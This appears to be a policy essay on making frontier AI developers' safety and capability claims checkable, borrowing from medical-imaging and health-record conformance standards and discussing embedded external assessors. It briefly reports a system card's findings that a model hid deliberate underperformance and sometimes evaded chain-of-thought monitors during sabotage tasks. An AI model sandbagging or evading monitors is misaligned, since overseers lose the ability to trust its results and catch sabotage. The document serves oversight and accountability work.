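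In September, Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* that OpenAI had since released three major models or previews without giving a tier in any category: the GPT-5.6 preview in June, GPT-5.6 in July and GPT-6 Astra in September. The Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had broken the law at least three times that year. Its founder, Tyler Johnston, said that companies may choose their own rules, but "once you've set the rules, you have to follow through with it."

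OpenAI replied that it was confident it had complied. It said that its approach is founded on its other document, the Preparedness Framework, and that the newer framework explains how its practices match legal requirements. The system cards for GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 do report results under the Preparedness Framework, but the Midas Project objected that that framework includes no assessment of loss of control.

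The promise is weaker than the news report suggests. OpenAI writes that it estimates risks with tiers "where appropriate and practicable". It defines tiers for only three of the four categories, because it considers its approach to harmful manipulation exploratory, and it describes most of the loss-of-control tiers as exploratory too. It also says it will publish "details" of its assessments in system cards or other reports, but does not specifically promise to publish the tiers. A lawyer could use these phrases to defend OpenAI. However, OpenAI also writes, with no such qualification, that it reviews the tiers for each category when it decides whether to accept a risk. If it did so for Astra, it presumably had at least some tiers it could have published.

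The omission makes little practical difference for cyber offence, because a reader can guess the tier. Tier 3 requires a model to find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help, which closely resembles the "critical" level that OpenAI assigned to Astra.

Loss of control is different because readers cannot work out for themselves whether Astra reaches tier 2. To do so, a model must have roughly the impact of a human expert on complex, sustained tasks and be able to evade detection reliably, including by people who monitor its chain of thought. The system card reports that Astra could hide deliberate underperformance when testers pushed it to do so, and that it could "sometimes" evade OpenAI's monitors when asked to carry out certain kinds of sabotage. Whether this amounts to tier 2 depends on how often Astra evaded the monitors and what OpenAI means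 by "reliably". Only OpenAI has the full results, so its own verdict would have given readers new information.

The card's change log has four entries dated after the complaint, the last on September 29, and none of them records the addition of tiers. In February, Fortune (2026) had reported an earlier, similar dispute, in which the Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking its safety commitments when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model.

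Anyone can confirm that the tiers are missing by reading two public documents, which are free and take an afternoon to read. The omission doesn't prove that OpenAI skipped the assessments, since it may have done them and left out the results. It also doesn't settle whether the company broke the law, which would depend on how a court read the qualifications. Finding out which assessments took place would require internal records or testimony from employees.

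### What went into the model

Claims about training are the hardest for outsiders to check, partly because developers make so few of them. In the training section of Astra's system card, OpenAI writes that it used "diverse datasets" and filtered them, a description so general that almost no evidence could contradict it. The section names no dataset and gives no figure for computation.

An outsider could find evidence against a specific claim about training data but could not confirm it. If a developer stated that it had not trained a model on a certain newspaper, and the model then reproduced long passages from the newspaper's unpublished archive, that would be strong evidence that the statement was false. If the model reproduced nothing, it might still have learned from the articles without memorizing them.

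Outsiders can estimate the computation used to train a model by multiplying the number of chips by the speed of each chip, the share of that speed the developer achieves in practice, and the length of the training run. If a developer uses 20,000 chips, each capable of 10¹⁵ operations a second, at 40% of full speed for 90 days, the total is about 6 × 10²⁵ operations, which is below the threshold of 10²⁶ in the state laws. An outsider who thought the developer had used 40,000 chips would get about 1.2 × 10²⁶ and wrongly conclude that the model was above the threshold.

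On December 4, 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that public estimates of the computation used for Claude models had typically been too high. He added that the company had used fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier.

Laws with a computation threshold can miss capable models. Many people may have assumed that California's law covered Claude models that were below its threshold. Anthropic publishes system cards anyway, but another company with an equally capable model could publish nothing. The EU's lower threshold of 10²⁵ operations would cover a model trained with 6 × 10²⁵, but powerful models could eventually fall below that threshold too as developers learn to get more from the same computation.

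Kaplan's statement is a self-declaration. There is no particular reason to doubt it, but a lower figure can free a model from legal duties, so a regulator should not simply accept a developer's own figure. The statement also covers "most" models without giving a figure for each, and a model's figure may depend on whether the developer counts later rounds of training. A regulator could settle the matter with records of how many chips ran and for how long, which the developer has and its cloud provider may have too.

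## What would a checkable declaration for a frontier model contain?

AI developers could make many of their claims checkable by publishing, for each claim, which model version they tested, which test they used and how to repeat it. DICOM vendors can leave much of this out because the standard already defines each function.

### Which features of DICOM carry over

A fixed vocabulary like DICOM's would work well for a model's interface, since developers could easily agree on names for the kinds of file a model accepts. Agreeing on what counts as "refusing dangerous requests" or "loss of control" would be much harder. Developers could get around this by naming the test instead of the property. "Answered 3 of the 600 requests on list A" has a definite meaning, even if people disagree about whether list A is a good measure of safety.

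Each test would need an identifier that covers the questions, the software around the model, the reasoning setting and the grading method. The standard and adapted set-ups of ARC-AGI-3 would then have different identifiers, so readers would be less likely to compare scores from the two. The model would need an identifier too. A developer could publish a cryptographic hash of the model file, a short string that changes if anyone alters even one number in the file. An auditor on the developer's premises could recompute the hash to confirm that the model in use is the one the developer tested. Customers could not, because they see only the model's answers.

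The DICOM template keeps every heading in place even when a section does not apply, so readers can see the gaps. If an AI template had a row for each risk category, OpenAI, which gave no tier for loss of control, would have had to leave that row visibly blank. But companies might fill in the rows without disclosing anything, for example by writing "N/A" or "Proprietary" in every awkward one. Separate codes for "does not apply", "not tested" and "tested but withheld" would make this harder, because each is a factual claim that an auditor could find false. The developer should also state how many tests it ran under each heading, so that readers can tell if it published only some of the results.

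Any fixed list will miss something, so developers need to be able to add their own entries, as DICOM allows with private SOP classes. A developer could mark a test it added as private, so readers would know not to compare the score with another company's.

A conformance statement applies to particular versions of a product. AI developers can change a model, its hidden instructions or the filters around it at any time, so a declaration might be out of date within days. The developer could give each combination of model, instructions and filters a build number and return that number with every answer. For each new build, the developer could rerun the quick, cheap tests overnight. The declaration would keep the old results of slow or expensive tests, marked with the build they came from.

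Even so, tests of the released build would not cover earlier versions. *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), by the evaluation group Apollo Research, argues that testing only the final version could not have caught problems like the Hugging Face attack, which arose much earlier in development. Apollo Research hoped to work inside AI companies, so it had an interest in this conclusion, but the point about timing is sound. A declaration also needs rows for the models a developer uses internally.

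A public test tool is the hardest feature to transfer to frontier models. A manufacturer that fixes every error DVTk reports has improved its scanner, but a model trained on the test questions may only have memorized the answers. Suppose a model can solve 60% of questions it has never seen, and its training data included 100 of a test's 400 questions with their answers. If it gets those 100 right and solves 180 of the other 300, it scores 70%. It would score about 60% on a new set of questions.

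An outside body could keep the scored questions secret, much as ARC Prize does, and replace them regularly, but then nobody else could repeat exactly the same test.

### What has no counterpart

A developer can declare what happened in a test, but there is no agreed standard for what result would make a model safe enough. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, met this problem when it examined a report by Anthropic on the risks of automating AI research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's July models had been low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed their early warning threshold. METR had seen a private version of the report and extensive internal data, but this access alone did not settle where the threshold lay.

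In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026), who worked on METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack, argues that companies' claims about losing control of AI are too imprecise to verify or disprove. She thinks the world first needs far more concrete evidence, published in enough detail for outside scientists to form their own opinions.

This objection to a template is serious, because a neat row in a table can make an immature test look settled, but it applies mainly to loss of control. Checking whether a model accepts a 500-page document, or counting how many of 600 requests it refused, doesn't require a theory of AI risk. On less mature subjects, the template could include the test and its result but leave out the verdict.

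AI also has no equivalent of the second machine in a DICOM connection, which quickly exposes a false claim about a whole function. When a safeguard fails and the model answers a dangerous request, the person who asked has no reason to complain, and anyone harmed later may never learn where the answer came from. Ordinary customers rarely test safeguards, so someone has to look for these failures deliberately.

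### A declaration for an invented model

The table below shows part of a declaration for Tern 4, an invented model from an invented company. All the figures are made up. Customers use build 4.0.1.

| Claim | Scope and version | Test | Who ran it | Result, with 95% range | How an outsider could repeat it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finds a fact in a very long document | Build 4.0.1; English documents of 500,000 tokens (word fragments) | One invented fact placed at random in each of 200 documents | The developer | Found 194 (97%; 94% to 99%) | Any customer can run the published program for about $300 |
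| Solves most puzzles in a named benchmark | Build 4.0.1; standard set-up, high reasoning setting | 400 secret puzzles | An independent testing organization | Solved 280 (70%; 65% to 74%) | Ask the organization for a new run, or try its 50 public puzzles |
| Refuses to help with chemical weapons | Build 4.0.1 without filters; single requests in English | 600 requests on a confidential list | The developer | No failures (failure rate below 0.5%) | Approved testers can get the list from a public institute |
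| Most skilled attackers fail to get past the safeguards | Build 4.0.1 with all filters; 40 hours per attacker | Ten attackers each try to get one forbidden answer | An outside security company | Two succeeded (20%; 6% to 51%) | Other testers can follow the published rules, with the developer's permission |
| Gives novices little help with dangerous laboratory work | Build 4.0.0 without filters | 100 volunteers try a harmless substitute task, half with the model and half with a search engine | A university laboratory | 9 of 50 succeeded with the model, 7 of 50 without (4 points more; 10 fewer to 18 more) | A laboratory with ethical approval and access to the model can follow the published plan |
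| An outside laboratory tested the model before release | Build 4.0.0; two weeks in October | Laboratory's own choice of tests | A named laboratory | Completed; the developer removed two paragraphs from the report | Read the laboratory's report, or ask the laboratory |
| Training took fewer than 10²⁶ operations | All training up to build 4.0.1 | Calculation from records of chip use | The developer | 6 × 10²⁵, accurate to within 10% | A regulator can compare the cloud provider's records; the public cannot |
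| Will never resist human control | All builds and all uses | None known | Nobody | NOT CHECKABLE: developer's opinion | No known procedure |

The ranges show how far chance alone might have moved each result. Only two of the ten attackers succeeded, but the range extends slightly above half, so the test does not quite establish that most attackers would fail. A reader who saw only "20%" would probably think it did.

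The trial with novices is also inconclusive. The volunteers with the model did only slightly better, but the range includes up to 18 extra successes per 100 people. The laboratory would need more than 400 volunteers in each group to narrow the range to about 5 points either way. The developer might reasonably decide that this is too expensive, but readers should know how much doubt remains.

Both the novices and the outside laboratory used build 4.0.0. The results probably still hold for build 4.0.1 if the developer only corrected a spelling mistake in the model's hidden instructions, but they may not if it retrained the model. The declaration should therefore list the changes between builds.

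Some tests contain hazardous details. If the developer published its 600 requests about chemical weapons, the list could give an attacker ideas, and the developer might be tempted to train later models to refuse those exact wordings. The developer could instead give the list to a public institute and publish a hash of it before running the test. An approved tester could later hash the institute's copy and compare the result with the published hash to confirm that nobody had replaced the difficult requests with easy ones.

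The claim about human control belongs in the table even though nobody can check it, because the developer might otherwise make the same claim in a press release without warning that it can't be checked. The developer could also replace it with a narrower claim, such as "in 1,000 simulated tasks, the model never disabled its monitor after an instruction to stop". Others could repeat that test, although the model might recognize the simulation and behave differently elsewhere.

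### Formats that software can read

If developers published these tables as structured data, software could compare them. Medical records systems already publish declarations in this form. Many use Fast Healthcare Interoperability Resources (FHIR), a standard for exchanging patients' records that is maintained by the standards organization HL7. A FHIR server provides a declaration called a capability statement whenever another program requests it. HL7's *Resource CapabilityStatement* specifies fixed codes for stating which kinds of record the server holds, whether other programs can read or change them, and which fields they can search.

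HL7 defines three kinds of statement, which cover a particular installation, a software product, or a buyer's requirements. A hospital can list its requirements and compare them with each vendor's statement, and a government agency buying AI could do the same. Separate statements for products and installations would also suit AI, because two companies may put different filters around the same model. However, HL7 makes the software's version number optional, which would be a mistake for models that change often.

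A FHIR statement can also import another statement and add to it. This could help small developers, who might struggle to afford a full set of tests. A company that built a tutoring service on Tern 4 could import the model's rows and test only what it had changed, but it would have to repeat the safeguard tests if it retrained the model. Lawmakers could require the most expensive trials only from large developers and let others enter "not tested".

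The US Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC) monitors FHIR servers through its Lantern project. According to ONC's *Lantern*, the project's software queries the servers' published addresses, records whether they respond, and looks for changes that may signal noncompliance. ONC's *Lantern Data Sources And Algorithms* describes basic checks run on every server and further checks for the version of FHIR each server declares.

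Lantern's experience shows why machine-readable risk summaries may be hard to process automatically if Illinois requires them without common fields. US rules required developers of certified health software to publish machine-readable lists of server addresses but did not prescribe a format. ONC's *Lighting the Way for FHIR® API Implementation* (2023) describes four developers who produced four different lists, so the Lantern team needed separate software to read each one. The lists generally identified organizations only by name, and when the team searched a national register for "Akron Children's Hospital", it found six possible matches.

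In a poll at ONC's 2021 workshop, 75% of attendees said that adopting a common format would take little or no additional effort, though they may have been more willing than most to adopt one.

A machine-readable declaration can still be wrong. *Data quality and timeliness analysis for post-vaccination adverse event cases* describes a US project whose researchers planned to use capability statements to find out which records they could retrieve from their partners' servers. But the record systems had a second layer of security that could deny access to data the statements listed as available, so the researchers had to work with each partner's IT staff and test the connections by hand.

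HL7 defines a common format for FHIR test scripts, which check whether a system follows the standard and behaves correctly. IHE's *Do_This_First tests* requires vendors to check their capability statements with validation software before a Connectathon, where monitors can retrieve the statements from the running systems. The software checks the statement itself, while tests with other vendors' products show whether the declared functions work.

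AI agents have begun to exchange declarations too. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic introduced in 2024, connects models to outside tools and data. When two programs connect through it, each declares the protocol version and features it supports, much like two DICOM machines. Google's Agent2Agent protocol (A2A), from 2025, uses an "agent card" to list an agent's skills and network address. Both protocols have public test suites, but these check only whether software exchanges messages correctly. An agent that lists "booking flights" as a skill could pass them and still often book the wrong flight.

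The closest thing to a template for evaluations of dangerous capabilities is STREAM, a checklist for developers' reports on chemical and biological tests. McCaslin and colleagues (2025) proposed it in *STREAM (ChemBio)* because many reports did not give third parties enough information to judge the quality of the tests. It has 28 criteria in six categories, with examples of good reporting. Outsiders can also use the checklist, and *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) applies it to three reports from spring 2025. But STREAM has no test suite that could show whether a reported score is true, so a developer could meet all 28 criteria while reporting a false score.

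The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has also worked on a draft standard for documenting AI models and datasets, and intends for standards bodies to develop it further. Such a standard could give developers common headings, but someone would still have to test the claims under each heading.

### Who could check the rest

A public body could test a random sample of rows, as ENERGY STAR does with products. If five rows in a 100-row declaration were false and the body repeated the tests for 20 rows chosen at random, it would have about a 68% chance of finding at least one false row. If only one row were false, the chance would be 20%. Random sampling is therefore better at catching a careless developer than one that makes a single important false claim. The body could improve its chances of catching the second kind by more often choosing rows that matter most for sales or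 legal duties.

Paid auditors could do the same work, and those that Illinois will require from 2028 could ask a developer to repeat selected tests in front of them. An auditor who hopes to be rehired may go easy on the developer, even if the fee doesn't depend on the result. It would help if a public body chose the rows and kept them secret until the day of the test. That would make it harder for a developer to do what eClinicalWorks allegedly did and prepare for particular questions.

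Neither arrangement would work well for claims about training or internal use, where the tester needs to know which records exist. In autumn 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI began letting outside assessors work inside the companies. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company cannot publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it could help malicious actors and some is commercially sensitive. Anthropic therefore shows the evidence to evaluators, who publish their conclusions. In November, OpenAI named four assessors in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*.

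| Assessor | What it examines | Main terms |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Risks from Anthropic's models and practices | Six staff with employee-like access; Anthropic can require some redactions but cannot veto a report |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models try to subvert human control, and whether OpenAI would notice | Six staff for four months; limits on contact with employees and on publishing what they say |
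| Transluce at OpenAI | The quality of OpenAI's own tests for problems such as deception | Six weeks; no published results on models that OpenAI uses only internally |
| METR at OpenAI | Misbehaviour during OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) | METR sets its own priorities within the run and access agreed with OpenAI |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | The internal workings of models during training | Findings mainly for OpenAI's researchers, with some publication |

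*Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports the absence of a veto at Anthropic, and *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports the power to redact. *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (Apollo Research, 2026) gives the length and subjects of Apollo's work. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes further terms and OpenAI's descriptions of the other assessments.

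Mowshowitz welcomes OpenAI's program but points out that it falls short of the employee-level access that its chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports similar criticism from Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale. She said only two of the four assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages.

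Apollo Research must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with any employee OpenAI has not approved. It can publish what it learns from employees only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. OpenAI told NPR that no standards exist yet for embedded assessments, that assessors can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

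The terms matter because, under ISO/IEC's classification, an assessor controlled by a developer would count as part of the developer. Transluce, a nonprofit, writes in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that it accepts no payment from OpenAI and has editorial control of its report. But OpenAI approves the staff who take part, decides on requests for more access, and can ask for redactions. Transluce will publish what it requested and what OpenAI refused. It will also give the unredacted findings to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so at least one body outside the company's management will see them.

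Even an assessor with very good access may be unable to show readers the evidence for its conclusions. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the assessors were free to share their main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they found most informative, saying it could help other AI developers move faster. Much of that evidence had more than one plausible interpretation, so an outside scientist might have read it differently.

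METR was allowed to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether they affected its findings, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. In a declaration for a real model, the column on who ran each test could similarly record who paid, what access the developer refused, and what the developer removed from the report. Without those details, "independently tested" could mean either six people with employee-like access or a short visit to look at documents the developer had picked.
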